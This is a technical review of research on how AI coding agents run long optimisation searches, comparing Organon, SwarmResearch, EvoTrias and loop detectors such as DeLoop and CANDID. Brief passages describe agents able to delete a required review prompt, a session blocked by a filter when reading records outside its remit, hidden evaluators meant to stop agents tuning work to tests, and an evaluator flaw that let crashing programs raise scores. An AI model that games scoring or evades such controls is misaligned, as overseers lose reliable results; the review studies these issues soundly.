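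Over 21 tasks, the agent made a median of 13 search calls, ranging from 2 to 18. The first call typically covered four candidates. On 19 tasks, calls in the last third of the run were longer on average than in the first third. On one kernel task, they grew from between four and nine candidates each to 18. After the first call, the agent revised its procedure before 80% of the remaining calls.

Longer intervals make sense late in a run, when it takes more candidates to tell whether a revision worked. But they let a bad revision use up as many as 18 of the 100 candidates before the agent looks at the results.

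On some tasks, Organon's agent also wrote its own rules for handling plateaus into the search. For one kernel, the software switched to exploration after three attempts in a row without a new best. For another, it considered a wider range of parents after ten selections without a new best. CORAL starts every task with a patience of five, while Organon's agent chose a value after seeing how the task behaved.

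When the agent reviewed its circle-packing run, the best sum of the radii had risen by less than 0.0001 in 17 attempts. The agent reran its best program and got a different sum, because the result depended on how much time had passed. Workers given the code therefore did not get the solution it had found, a cause that no score-based rule could have identified. The agent saved the positions and radii of the 26 circles as data, checked them and passed them to every worker. During the next call, the sum rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353.

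Other plateaus lasted much longer. The agent made 35 attempts at a geometry task without a new best result, and 41 at an autocorrelation task, although it was reviewing its search regularly. Ahmed and colleagues link the end of each plateau to a particular revision, but they ran each task only once and warn that the timing doesn't prove the revision was responsible.

They also report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first revision typically came after four candidates, when about 96% of the budget remained.

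### When the agent's own revisions go wrong

An agent that rewrites its search procedure can also break it. In one Organon run, a new rule for choosing which programs to keep ranked them in reverse, so it kept the five weakest and discarded the strongest. In another, the agent meant to give its workers a mixture of tasks, but told them to repair something in 28 of 32 attempts. In a third, the procedure stored the first line of every worker's report as a lesson for later workers, but that line was always the same preamble.

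The agent found these mistakes by comparing its software's logs with what it had intended the software to do. Correcting the reversed rule brought back a discarded program, and the run's final winner descended from that program. Every run included at least one such correction, and in 12 of the 21 runs the agent withdrew an earlier revision. These corrections are encouraging, but the list can only include errors that someone noticed. In one contest run, none of the last 23 attempts beat the previous best, and the agent attributed this to its own demand for larger structural changes.

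The agent's review casts doubt on EvoX's result on the Prism task. The agent found that four independently built programs scored identically on 300 test cases, and a separate check on some of these cases found no room for improvement. The agent concluded that the score of 26.26 could not rise, and the run ended after 16 candidates.

EvoX's best run had a reported score of 30.5, but Qu and colleagues found that the original evaluator skipped any test case on which a program failed, so a program could raise its average by crashing on hard cases. Once they corrected this, EvoX also scored 26.26. The 30.5 may well have come from skipped cases, in which case the shared plateau was a real limit.

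### Organon's results

Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, giving each the same main model and a limit of 100 candidates. On ten programming-contest problems, scored on a scale like a competitor's rating, Organon averaged 2,479 and led on every problem. EvoX had the next-best average, 2,056. Organon also produced the fastest code for three of four kernels. It led on only one of three mathematical tasks, and its advantage on four computer-systems tasks was small or zero.

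Although the systems were compared at equal numbers of candidates, Organon did more work per candidate on several tasks. Its agent added steps that compiled a candidate, tested it and sent it back for repair before the official scoring, and these repairs did not count as extra candidates. This additional work probably explains some of Organon's lead. The study also didn't test a version of Organon with a fixed review schedule, so it doesn't show what the agent gained by choosing when to review.

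### SwarmResearch and review from outside

In *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, July 2026), an orchestrator decides the direction of the search, rather than the agents that write the code. It starts short-lived search agents and receives a summary from each when it finishes. Some are explorers, which start with an empty context and try one new idea. Others are optimisers, which inherit an earlier agent's conversation and refine its solution. When progress plateaus, the orchestrator starts more explorers, some from the best solution and some from the original baseline. It judges when to do this from the summaries rather than from a count of failures, and the search agents have no say in this review.

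A case study on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model checks it, shows how a fresh start can help. Other agents had worked at length on rules for accepting drafts. The 23rd agent to finish, which had started from the baseline, instead wrote code that processed several texts at once. This became the most valuable part of SwarmResearch's solution, which ran 4.58 times as fast as ordinary decoding. CORAL reached 2.26 times and plain autoresearch 1.80, but SwarmResearch had an extra 11 hours beforehand to analyse the baseline. Existing software already processes several texts at once.

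Across 15 other tasks, with one run each, SwarmResearch beat CORAL on ten, tied on two and lost on three. By the published scores, SwarmResearch beat EvoX on 12, although Virk and colleagues count 13. They argue that CORAL's shared memory draws agents towards a single approach, but their test put CORAL at a disadvantage by giving its four agents only $50 in total per task. Qu and colleagues put the cost of a three-hour run at $30 to $60 for a single agent. On four of the ten tasks that SwarmResearch won, CORAL's own paper reports a single-agent score better than SwarmResearch's.

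A smaller experiment with repeated runs is more informative. Virk and colleagues limited the orchestrator to choosing which earlier version each new agent should start from. They compared it with groups of agents that could read one another's work and chose their own starting versions. Both arrangements had 60 iterations and three runs per task. For the groups, the table gives the best result from five combinations of group size and number of rounds.

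| Task | Agents choose | Orchestrator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.4649 | 1.4652 |
| Signal processing | 0.6369 | 0.6787 |
| Circle packing | 2.244 | 2.294 |
| Cloud data transfer (lower is better) | 714.3 | 672.3 |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,775 | 4,049 |

The orchestrator did better on four of the five tasks and added only 7.7% to the tokens generated. But it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the search agents used the weaker MiniMax M2.5, which had struggled as an orchestrator. The improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's judgement rather than from having a separate reviewer.

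### Self-set review against outside review

Of these studies, the SwarmResearch experiment comes closest to testing who should choose the direction. The closest comparison of review timing is between Organon and EvoX, which runs its checks at fixed intervals. Organon clearly outperformed EvoX on the contest problems, but it could also build diagnostic tools and repair candidates, so its lead can't be attributed to better timing.

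A supervisor outside the agents' work can still have the habits that get agents stuck. When given few instructions, Virk and colleagues' orchestrator gradually moved its agents onto the single best approach and prescribed specific ideas to them. The researchers had to write instructions against both habits, and even then the orchestrator had trouble directing agents towards current weaknesses. Sending agents to explore other approaches can also be the wrong response. On a contest problem about moving boxes between stacks, SwarmResearch scored 1,992, while CORAL kept refining a strong approach and reached 2,618.

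Organon's reviews suggest that an agent can find real faults in its own search when it has complete logs and can act on them. That is a reason to let agents add reviews and adjust their timing, but not to let them delete the pivot heartbeat, because an agent that skips a review doesn't read the logs. An experiment with CORAL could test this directly by locking the heartbeat in some runs and leaving it editable in others. At $30 to $60 per run, ten runs of each kind would cost $600 to $1,200.

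## Search decisions taken away from the coding agent: EvoTrias

In EvoTrias, released in November 2026, an ordinary program controls when the search changes direction, and the coding agent can't override it. A CORAL agent, by contrast, can delete the prompt to change direction. On a signal-processing task, runs directed by the EvoTrias program averaged 0.760, while runs in which the agent directed its own search averaged 0.639 and used 19% more tokens. Each average covers only three runs. Other recent systems do well with an agent directing the search, so the result may depend on the model and on what the agent is allowed to do.

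### Three decisions and who makes them

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides program evolution into three decisions. Governing means choosing which earlier candidates to build on, which lessons to pass on and when to change direction. Proposing means writing the next candidate, and judging means deciding whether it is valid and what it scores. In AdaEvolve, a program governs and a single model call proposes, whereas a CORAL agent does both. EvoTrias leaves governing to a program, called the controller here, and proposing to a full coding agent. It also hides the evaluator's code from the agent, which might otherwise tune its work to the test cases.

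A standard run has 50 tasks, each of which can produce one valid candidate. A model first writes four different approaches to the problem, and the descendants of each form a lineage. For every later task, the controller picks a parent, some notes and up to three other candidates as inspiration, then starts a fresh agent session with them. Up to four sessions run at once. A filter stops each session from opening anything else in the run's history. In one circle-packing run, the session building candidate 9 tried to read the evaluation record of candidate 8, and the filter blocked the attempt because the controller had not selected that candidate.

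If a candidate fails, the session may try to repair it twice, and it must stop at the first valid result. This limit would end AVO's chains of compilation errors after three attempts, but it would also cut off a difficult rewrite that needed a fourth.

The controller divides tasks among lineages by comparing each lineage's target share of candidates with its actual share so far. The target depends mainly on the lineage's best score. Suppose one lineage has a target of 40% and an actual share of 60%, while a weaker one has a target of 20% and an actual share of 10%. The ratios of target to actual share are about 0.7 and 2, so the next task will probably go to the weaker lineage. On one programming-contest problem, a starting program scored higher than two of the other three, but its descendants never scored above 28.7 out of 100. The controller gave that lineage 3 of the 45 later candidates,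 and the other three lineages scored above 92.

The controller also decides which results are worth a note. After the first ten tasks, it requests one when a candidate's score differs from its parent's by more than a threshold of 2 to 5%, or when a session repairs a failure or gives up. A gain must also bring the candidate close to the best score so far. Later sessions receive notes about losses as warnings about one implementation, not as bans on a whole method. This allows for cases like AVO's register split, which helped only because of an earlier change.

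### The stall detector

Let b_n be the best score so far after the *n*th valid candidate. The detector compares it with the best score *w* valid candidates earlier:

I_n = (b_n − b_{n−w}) / max(|b_{n−w}|, ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A window counts as stalled if I_n ≤ 0. The detector makes no judgement until the run has at least max(w, 5) valid candidates. It then triggers a request for guidance when a set number of consecutive windows have stalled and the latest candidate is not a new best. Any new best resets the count. By default, *w* is 5 and the required number of stalled windows is 4.

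These two settings amount to a patience of eight, because the fifth valid candidate after a new best completes the first stalled window and the eighth completes the fourth. The chance of a false alarm during any one wait, by the (1 − q)^k formula, is 1% at the success rate of the single CORAL agent on the kernel task, 51% at AVO's rate and 79% at the rate of Karpathy's two-day run. Ai and colleagues tested the defaults only in 50-task runs, and a week-long search would probably need a higher patience.

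The division in the formula has no effect on the trigger. The best score so far never falls, so I_n is either positive or exactly zero, and the detector checks only whether there has been a new best. PACEvolve and AdaEvolve take the size of a gain into account, but in EvoTrias an improvement in the sixth decimal place resets the count just as a large one would. A long sweep of constants or a series of lucky measurements could therefore keep the detector from triggering indefinitely.

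Failed candidates don't enter the sequence, so EvoTrias would not have treated the repeated timeouts of Amazon's evaluator as a sign of a shortage of ideas. However, a run in which every candidate crashed would never trigger a request.

### From a request to a retired direction

Once the detector fires, the controller assembles a request and a fresh model session answers it. The request contains:

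- the best candidate, with an excerpt of its code and its detailed measurements;
- the length of the stall and how much of the budget the run has used;
- a summary of each lineage and of the notes;
- every earlier direction, with the results it produced.

The model returns one to three directions, each based on a different kind of approach. Each direction includes an implementation plan, cautions, a list of tactics to avoid and a statement of whether it refines, departs from or replaces the current best. The controller accepts the answer only if it has the required form. This check can reject an answer with a missing plan but can't detect a bad plan, so the only way to test a direction's quality is to assign tasks to it.

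Directions become active one at a time, and each guides at most two tasks. A guided task always starts from the current best candidate, and the agent's instructions give the direction priority over the agent's own ideas for combining earlier programs. The controller then records whether the result set a new best, improved on its parent, made no difference, scored worse or failed. After its two tasks, the direction joins the history included in the next request.

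The next request includes the failures because the model that answers it has no memory of earlier rounds and could easily suggest the same thing again. Its instructions forbid repeating a direction that brought no improvement unless the reason for the failure has changed. The history consists of scores and outcomes, but two poor scores may reflect poor implementations of a good idea. The second use of a direction starts from the best candidate again, so it builds on the first only if the first set a new best.

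Although the controller sets the timing and the starting point, it can't force an agent to carry out a direction properly. The agent's instructions require its program to run the strategy it claims to use, but the filter doesn't enforce this.

### Fourteen points in space

Ai and colleagues describe one run in detail. The task is to place 14 points in three-dimensional space so that the squared ratio of the smallest to the largest distance between points is as high as possible. A score of 1 matches the arrangement AlphaEvolve had found. The run had reached 0.9931 when the controller sent its first request, after 11 results without a new best. Under the formula, eight such results would have been enough to trigger the request, and the delay may come from sessions still working in parallel.

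The run made three requests and received nine directions, each of which it used twice.

| Request | Direction | Approach | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | Optimise the true problem with explicit distance constraints | 0.9452, 0.99944 |
| 1 | D2 | Build the arrangement from published exact coordinates | 0.8803, 0.9331 |
| 1 | D3 | Start from published arrangements of points on a sphere | 0.9913, 0.9332 |
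| 2 | D4 | Polish D1's result with the earlier method | 0.99944, 0.99944 |
| 2 | D5 | Search around D1's result with an evolutionary optimiser | 0.99944, 0.99944 |
| 2 | D6 | Run D1's solver from more than 40 symmetric starts | 0.9908, 0.9412 |
| 3 | D7 | Solve for one angle in a design with two poles and two rings of six | 0.99944, 0.99944 |
| 3 | D8 | Keep D1's formulation but change the solver | 1.000013, 1.000013 |
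| 3 | D9 | Rerun D1's solver from 12 small changes to its best result | 1.0000159, 0.99944 |

Direction D1 ended the first stall. Earlier candidates had optimised a smooth approximation of the score and, according to the diagnosis in the request, all led to the same local optimum. D1 dropped the approximation and maximised a number *t* while requiring each of the 91 squared distances to be at least *t* and at most 1. Its first implementation scored far below the plateau, but its second set a new best. If each direction had been limited to one use, the search would have discarded the idea behind all the later progress.

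The second request brought no improvement. D8 and D9 then escaped the new plateau at 0.99944 by staying close to what already worked. D8 changed only the solver, and D9 moved the existing points slightly before solving again. The gain was about 0.06%, enough to pass the AlphaEvolve reference. CORAL's pivot prompt, which asks for a fundamentally different approach, would have steered the agent away from both changes.

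D4, D5 and D7 returned exactly 0.99944 in all six of their uses, but these scores may just be D1's result returned unchanged. The cautions attached to D4 and D7 included an instruction to return the starting arrangement, which came from D1, if the new method did worse. D5 began its search from that same arrangement. D8 had a similar caution, so its second score may be a copy of its first. Comparing the coordinates in the saved programs, or logging which part of the code produced the answer, would show whether the scores were copied. Ai and colleagues take the identical scores as evidence of a strong local optimum or a real limit, which is what agreement between unrelated methods usually suggests, and they describe D7 as rediscovering the optimum by a third kind of method. Even if the methods did reach 0.99944 independently, it was not the limit, because D8 and D9 did better.

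All three records set after the early part of the run came from guided tasks, but this overstates the value of the advice. Guided tasks always start from the best candidate, while other tasks often start from weaker ones, so guided tasks would set more records even with useless directions. Some unguided candidates also reached 0.9975 after the first request, well above the plateau that had prompted it. They might have ended that stall without help, unless they borrowed from D1's program.

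### How much the guidance helped

Ai and colleagues removed parts of the controller and ran each version three times with the GLM-5.2 model. The table gives the average and standard deviation.

| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoTrias | 2.6348 ± 0.0019 | 0.7329 ± 0.0058 |
| No guidance after stalls | 2.6087 ± 0.0102 | 0.7041 ± 0.0094 |
| No notes | 2.6122 ± 0.0264 | 0.7193 ± 0.0281 |
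| Selection rule that does not adapt | 2.6267 ± 0.0079 | 0.6926 ± 0.0132 |
| One initial approach instead of four | 2.5969 ± 0.0448 | 0.6763 ± 0.0554 |

Removing guidance lowered the score by 1.0% on circle packing and 3.9% on signal processing. Both drops are large compared with the spreads in the table, but three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. In the separate experiment described below, the same full system averaged 0.7597 on signal processing, with a standard deviation of 0.0317. That average differs from the one in the table by 0.027, nearly as much as the 0.029 that guidance appears to add. If the true run-to-run spread is 0.03, a difference of 0.029 between two three-run averages could easily arise by chance. Guidance probably helps, since removing it lowered the score on both tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

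Starting with four approaches instead of one seems to matter more. It needs no stall detector, and it also made the results more consistent.

The version without guidance lacked the directions, the timing and the restarts from the best candidate, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the detector's effect. Sending the same requests at fixed intervals would be a fairer test of the detector.

In an audit of 66 runs, the controller requested guidance 149 times, an average of 2.3 requests per run, and 60 of the runs had at least one request. The runs covered 12 mathematical and computer-systems problems, three times each, and 30 Frontier-CS problems, once each. Each request can lead to up to six guided tasks, so guidance could take up about 14 of the 50 tasks in an average run.

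The audit counts requests but not how many succeeded, so it shows only that the mechanism is used regularly. Some requests probably had no chance of working, because EvoTrias reached the maximum score of 100 on 8 of the 30 Frontier-CS problems and no direction could improve on that. The system has no rule for ending a run early, so it continues until the budget runs out.

### An agent that directs its own search

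Ai and colleagues tested who should direct the search by building a second version of EvoTrias in which the controller makes no search decisions. Instead, the session that writes a candidate also chooses its parent, decides when to change direction and writes notes freely, with access to the complete history. The model, the evaluator, the instructions for writing code and the budget of 50 tasks stayed the same. These runs are separate from those in the ablation, so their scores are comparable only with each other.

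| | Circle packing, controller | Circle packing, agent | Signal processing, controller | Signal processing, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.6340 ± 0.0026 | 2.6253 ± 0.0126 | 0.7597 ± 0.0317 | 0.6391 ± 0.0579 |
| Tokens per run (millions) | 25.9 | 33.2 | 27.6 | 32.8 |
| Tokens per task near the end | 383,000 | 675,000 | 418,000 | 605,000 |
| Lineages used after the start | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
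| Notes per run | 4.0 | 35 | 16.3 | 44.7 |

The circle-packing scores are too close to tell apart. On signal processing, the gap is about three times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence for so few runs. The agent-directed runs used 19 to 28% more tokens because each session read a longer history than the one before.

The agent-directed runs also narrowed their search early. On signal processing, every agent-directed run put all its later tasks into a single lineage. In all six agent-directed runs across the two problems, the best final program descended from the starting program that had scored highest at first. This happened in none of the six controller-directed runs, so initial scores were a poor guide to which starting program would lead to the best result. About 90% of the agents' notes came from attempts that had changed the score by less than 2%, and agents read these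 notes in every later session.

The shared history was enough to lead one new session after another to the same lineage. Each session in these runs began with an empty context, so the narrowing can't have come from an agent's attachment to its own earlier reasoning.

Ai and colleagues designed both versions, and gave the agent tools for directing the search but no advice on how to do it. The coding instructions also allowed a session to run only the evaluator, so the agent couldn't write small test programs to find out why a candidate was slow or inaccurate. Agents that have escaped plateaus by themselves, such as the kernel agents in *JustGoal*, relied on that kind of test. The experiment is good evidence against handing an agent a raw history and leaving it to choose, but weaker evidence against letting an agent with better tools direct the search.

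### Systems that leave the agent in charge

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a single agent full control of the search and let it run its own Python experiments. The agent decided what to test, when to return to an earlier version and when to restart. With a limit of 500 evaluator calls per problem size, it beat AdaEvolve in 15 of 20 comparisons on circle packing and tied in four. It also won all ten comparisons on the Heilbronn triangle problem. On transaction scheduling, it won with GPT-5 and lost with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

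The limit applied only to official evaluations. More than 70% of the agent's tool calls on these programming tasks ran its own Python analysis, which gave it information that AdaEvolve could get only from the evaluator. This may explain much of the lead, and it is also a good reason to let an agent experiment.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) handles the growing history by storing ideas, candidates and results in a database, which the agent queries for only what it needs. When the agent judges that it has stalled, or that its context has become too expensive, it records a lesson and ends the session, and a new session continues with the same database. The server also adds a short progress message to every score, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue wastes fewer model calls than CORAL's heartbeat interruptions. On Anthropic's kernel task, AgentDiscover reached 960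 cycles, fewer than any rival system they ran with the same model, Claude Opus 5, and the same budget. On 11 mathematical and systems tasks, it matched or beat every baseline that used the same model.

Such an agent still has to notice when it has stalled. EvoTrias's agent-directed version had no comparable database, so no one has tested whether a better memory would have prevented the narrowing.

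The strength of the model matters too. *SimpleEvol* (2026) compared frameworks across ten models and three optimisation problems and found that frameworks with fewer human-designed rules gained more from stronger models. EvoTrias's own results fit this pattern. On signal processing with GLM-5.2, EvoTrias scored 10% higher than a single CORAL agent, which directs its own search. With Claude Opus 5, the lead shrank to 0.8%, though part of the reason may be that both systems had little room left to improve. Ai and colleagues tested the agent-directed version only with GLM-5.2, so the large gap they found may not hold with other models.

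A controller can change during a run. The first version of *GEAR* (2026), an autoresearch system that keeps many candidates, put its search rules in the agent's prompt. The second moved them into code, so the agent could no longer skip steps such as changing the parent or combining two candidates. The third let the agent edit that code, and the agent made six changes in 100 experiments. In one, it noticed that the controller was proposing to combine a program with its own direct descendant, and it blocked such pairs. The agent still had to follow the rules at each step, but it could correct a bad one. It could also add a bad one, as happened in Organon, where an agent's own rule kept the weakest programs and discarded the strongest.

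### A search inside a 680,000-line code base

EvoTrias's most practical test was on OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation software, which has about 680,000 lines of C++ code. The agent had to improve the local search in one of the OR-Tools solvers. It could edit four files totalling 5,073 lines and had to work out for itself which functions mattered. A single model call of the kind AdaEvolve uses could not have read the whole code base.

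The evaluator ran each modified solver on 300 problems from an international solver competition, with one processor thread and a limit of 180 seconds per problem. On each problem, the modified and original solvers split one point according to the quality of their answers, or according to speed if the answers were equally good. An unchanged solver would average 0.5, and the published gains are relative to that figure.

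| | All 300 problems | Subset of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass by the agent (average of four) | −0.1% | +1.3% |
| Agent alone, 50 rounds | +4.6% | +2.2% |
| EvoTrias, 50 tasks | +13.2% | +16.9% |

A gain of 13.2% means the modified solver took 56.6% of the points, not that it ran 13.2% faster. With the agent alone, the share was 52.3%. Both results were obtained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

When the agent worked alone, every valid candidate became the starting point for the next round, even if it was worse than the one before. Autoresearch's simpler rule of discarding changes that don't help would have kept the agent from building on its mistakes. Some of EvoTrias's lead therefore probably comes from its ability to return to a good version, which doesn't require a stall detector.

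Ai and colleagues also measured the gains on the same problems that guided the search, and they do not report how the winning patches performed on others. The solver ran in a mode that used only local search, so a user of the complete solver might see a smaller benefit.

### The cost compared with CORAL and AdaEvolve

With scores averaged over both models, EvoTrias beat AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve and single-agent CORAL on all 12 mathematical and systems tasks. It beat four-agent CORAL on nine, but its average lead was only 0.6% and could be due to chance. On Frontier-CS, EvoTrias had a median score of 80.7, compared with 67.1 for four-agent CORAL. The medians exaggerate the difference, since EvoTrias won 10 of the 30 problems, lost 8 and tied 12.

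The saving over four-agent CORAL is clearer. On seven mathematical tasks, an EvoTrias run cost $41.37 on average, 64% less than the $115.10 for a four-agent CORAL run of the same duration. But a single CORAL agent cost about a quarter as much as four, or roughly $30, which is less than EvoTrias. The large saving is therefore over a group of agents that each direct their own search. EvoTrias can also run sessions in parallel at little extra cost, because each session reads only what the controller selects. Running four sessions at once took 74% less time than running one. With eight, the score on signal processing fell by 0.031, probably because more tasks started before the latest results were available.

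AdaEvolve uses even fewer tokens per candidate. Ai and colleagues gave each system as many tokens as EvoTrias uses in 50 tasks, again with three runs each.

| System | What the tokens buy | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | About 130 candidates | 2.6277 ± 0.0039 | 0.7273 ± 0.0042 |
| CORAL, one agent | About 3 hours | 2.6266 ± 0.0064 | 0.6781 ± 0.0593 |
| CORAL, four agents | About 45 minutes | 2.6216 ± 0.0204 | 0.6894 ± 0.0134 |
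| EvoTrias | 50 candidates | 2.6348 ± 0.0019 | 0.7329 ± 0.0058 |

On signal processing, AdaEvolve trailed EvoTrias by 0.037 when both systems had 50 candidates, but by only 0.006 with equal tokens, which is within normal variation between runs. When Ai and colleagues let AdaEvolve's model read and search files before writing each candidate, its score rose only from 0.696 to 0.710. That mode was more limited than EvoTrias's coding agent, so the result doesn't show how AdaEvolve would perform with a more capable agent.

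The choice between the two systems depends largely on how much processor time each evaluation takes. AdaEvolve produces about 2.6 times as many candidates for the same number of tokens, which hardly matters when a program takes seconds to score. But each OR-Tools candidate could take up to 15 hours of processor time to evaluate, so an agent that uses more tokens per candidate may well be cheaper overall.

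## Catching repeated actions in everyday agents: DeLoop, CANDID and Wink

EvoTrias's detector needs a score for every candidate, but most agents do ordinary jobs, such as fixing a bug, that produce no running score. A supervisor for these agents can look for the simplest unproductive cycle, in which the agent repeats an action. Software can detect exact repeats with little computation, but preventing them doesn't by itself help the agent finish its task. In one experiment, a filter blocked repeated actions, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before.

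### What counts as a repeat

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a method from Google for training agents to repeat themselves less, define a repeat by comparing steps. At step *t* the agent makes a tool call a_t, such as a search with its arguments, and receives an observation o_t. A function κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. The signature of the step is

x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t),

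and step *t* is a repeat if x_t = x_i for some earlier step *i*. The observations have to match byte for byte.

In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool found the next unvisited server and another marked a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. The agent later repeated the search twice and got the same answer, because it had not marked the server as visited. Eventually it marked the server, which ended the loop.

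The same call with a new result is not a repeat, because an agent that reruns a test after repairing the code needs the new result. But if the agent changes the code, reruns the test and gets exactly the same output, the definition wrongly counts the second test as a repeat, even though it showed that the change hadn't worked.

Other systems use stricter rules. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, detects a loop only after the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row. Any change in the arguments, such as reading the next part of a file, resets the count. These rules should raise fewer false alarms, but neither would have caught the server loop.

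### How often agents repeat themselves

Chen, Singh and colleagues measured repeats on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that take many tool calls. The small model Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29% of runs when it could see its full history. Agents that work for a long time usually can't keep their full history, so the software replaces older steps with a summary. The rate rose to 57% when the software summarised histories longer than 4,096 tokens, and to 65% when the limit was 2,048. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, rose from 33% to 62% on the tasks long enough to need a summary.

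Lost records explain part of this increase. At 300 points in these runs, the researchers either kept or deleted the record of the agent's latest call. Qwen3-8B repeated the call 3% of the time with the record and 49% without it. However, a quarter of the summarised runs repeated a call that was still verbatim in the context. Summaries that listed past actions hardly helped. The Amazon agent had a similar problem, since it kept trying 100 epochs even though it could see the written ban.

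Runs with a repeat failed more often than runs without one, at 85% against 68% for Qwen3-8B and 48% against 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeats may not be the cause, because hard tasks are more likely to fail and also take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to repeat itself. In the full-history runs, repeated calls that returned something new were more strongly linked to failure than exact repeats were, which fits this explanation.

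How common loops appear also depends on how they are measured. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents, tracks the state of the environment instead of the text of the calls. It defines a cycle as a sequence of actions that begins and ends in the same state, and a loop as a cycle that immediately repeats the previous one. This catches an agent that alternates between two actions, but only where software can read the full state. In a simulated web shop, loops made up 37% of actions for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was at most 0.2% in all five test environments. This is much lower than the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *DeLoop*, partly because *TIDE* counts the share of actions spent in loops, while *DeLoop* counts runs with even one repeat. Agents also did badly on some *TIDE* tasks where they looped little.

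### Turning repeats into training data

DeLoop changes the model before a run instead of interrupting it during one. For each repeated action, the software records the history just before it and pairs the repeat, which the model should avoid, with an action it should prefer. The preferred action is the first later one in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. In the server example, the model should avoid the search and prefer marking the server. Building the pairs doesn't require knowing whether the run succeeded, and 83% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

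The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. If *x* is the history, y⁺ the preferred action and y⁻ the repeated one, the training minimises

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the repeated one. In practice, the training made the repeated action far less likely and also made the preferred action slightly less likely. The model learned mainly what to avoid.

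The table compares this training with other ways of handling repeats, all for Qwen3-8B on the same 300 tasks.

| Version | Runs with a repeat | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Summarised history | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summarised, with a reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Summarised, ending the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
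| Summarised, with repeated calls blocked | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Summarised, after DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

DeLoop cut the number of steps by more than two thirds but barely changed the number of tasks solved. Some of the saving comes from giving up sooner. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model ended the task 24% of the time, compared with 4% before. Quitting early also lowers the loop rate, because it leaves the agent fewer chances to repeat itself. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19% of tasks. With the standard settings, repeats became rarer at every stage of a run, so quitting doesn't fully explain the improvement. Between the sixth and tenth steps, for example, repeats fell from 22% of steps to 4%.

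Larger models gained more. The share of tasks solved rose from 45% to 52% for Qwen3-14B and from 38% to 45% for Qwen3-32B, reversing most of the drop caused by summarising the history.

The blocker refused any call that the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed repeated calls in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the blocker, and the model still had to generate every refused call. About 30% of the original agent's repeated calls returned something new, so the blocker would also have withheld useful results. In an optimisation run, an agent that tried to rerun the tests after an edit would get the result from before it. A blocker for such runs would have to clear its record whenever the code changed.

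When stuck runs were ended, about ten fewer tasks out of 300 were solved, a difference that could be chance. But some loss makes sense, since 15% of the runs with a repeat succeeded.

### Different edits that fail in the same way

Exact matching misses many of the cycles that matter in programming. Suppose an agent makes three different edits to fix one failing test. Each edit is a new tool call, so none counts as a repeat. The test command is the same each time, but its output usually includes the running time, and a change from 2.38 to 2.41 seconds makes the observations differ. The detector records nothing, although the same test has failed three times for the same reason. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls this thrashing, in which an agent switches between fixes or keeps rewriting the same area while the tests fail as before.

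Comparing errors instead of actions catches more of these cases. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft and UC Berkeley that cuts the cost of coding agents, reduces each failed output to a standardised form of its first error line. The same error appeared more than once in 45 of 60 runs on real bugs from six software projects, including nine of the ten failed runs but also 36 of the 50 successful ones. If a supervisor had stopped every run at its first repeated error, only 20% of the stopped runs would otherwise have failed.

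The signature also misses AVO's chains of compilation errors, where each repair produces a new message. A broader match therefore catches more cycles but raises more false alarms, and it still misses some cycles. TokenEconomizer uses this match only as a first check. When it fires, a language model uses a short summary of recent actions to classify the agent as either stuck or making progress on a hard problem. If the model classifies the agent as stuck with high confidence, the system sends the agent a description of its recent actions and an instruction to try a different approach. If the pattern returns and the model again classifies the agent as stuck, the system ends the run. The whole system cut costs by 18 to 31% with about the same success, but it also removed unused tools and gave agents tips from earlier tasks, so how much of the saving came from loop detection is unknown.

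### CANDID's two-stage detection

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) applies the same two-stage design to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It uses small models that can run on a user's own hardware. Such an agent may press Ctrl+V repeatedly even though the clipboard is empty.

The first stage is a rule that compares the agent's proposed action with its last few actions. With the standard settings, it fires if:

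- the agent would click near the same place for the third time;
- it would scroll or wait for the third time;
- it would type the same text or press the same keys for the third time;
- its last two written responses were identical and it proposes the same kind of action again;
- its recent actions form a repeating cycle of two to four actions.

Many of these alarms are false, because reading a long page requires repeated scrolling. So in the second stage, the agent's own model uses the task, the current screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed action to judge whether the run is stagnant. Lee and Choi don't tell the model why the rule fired, so that the alarm doesn't influence its judgement. If the model detects progress, the agent continues as planned.

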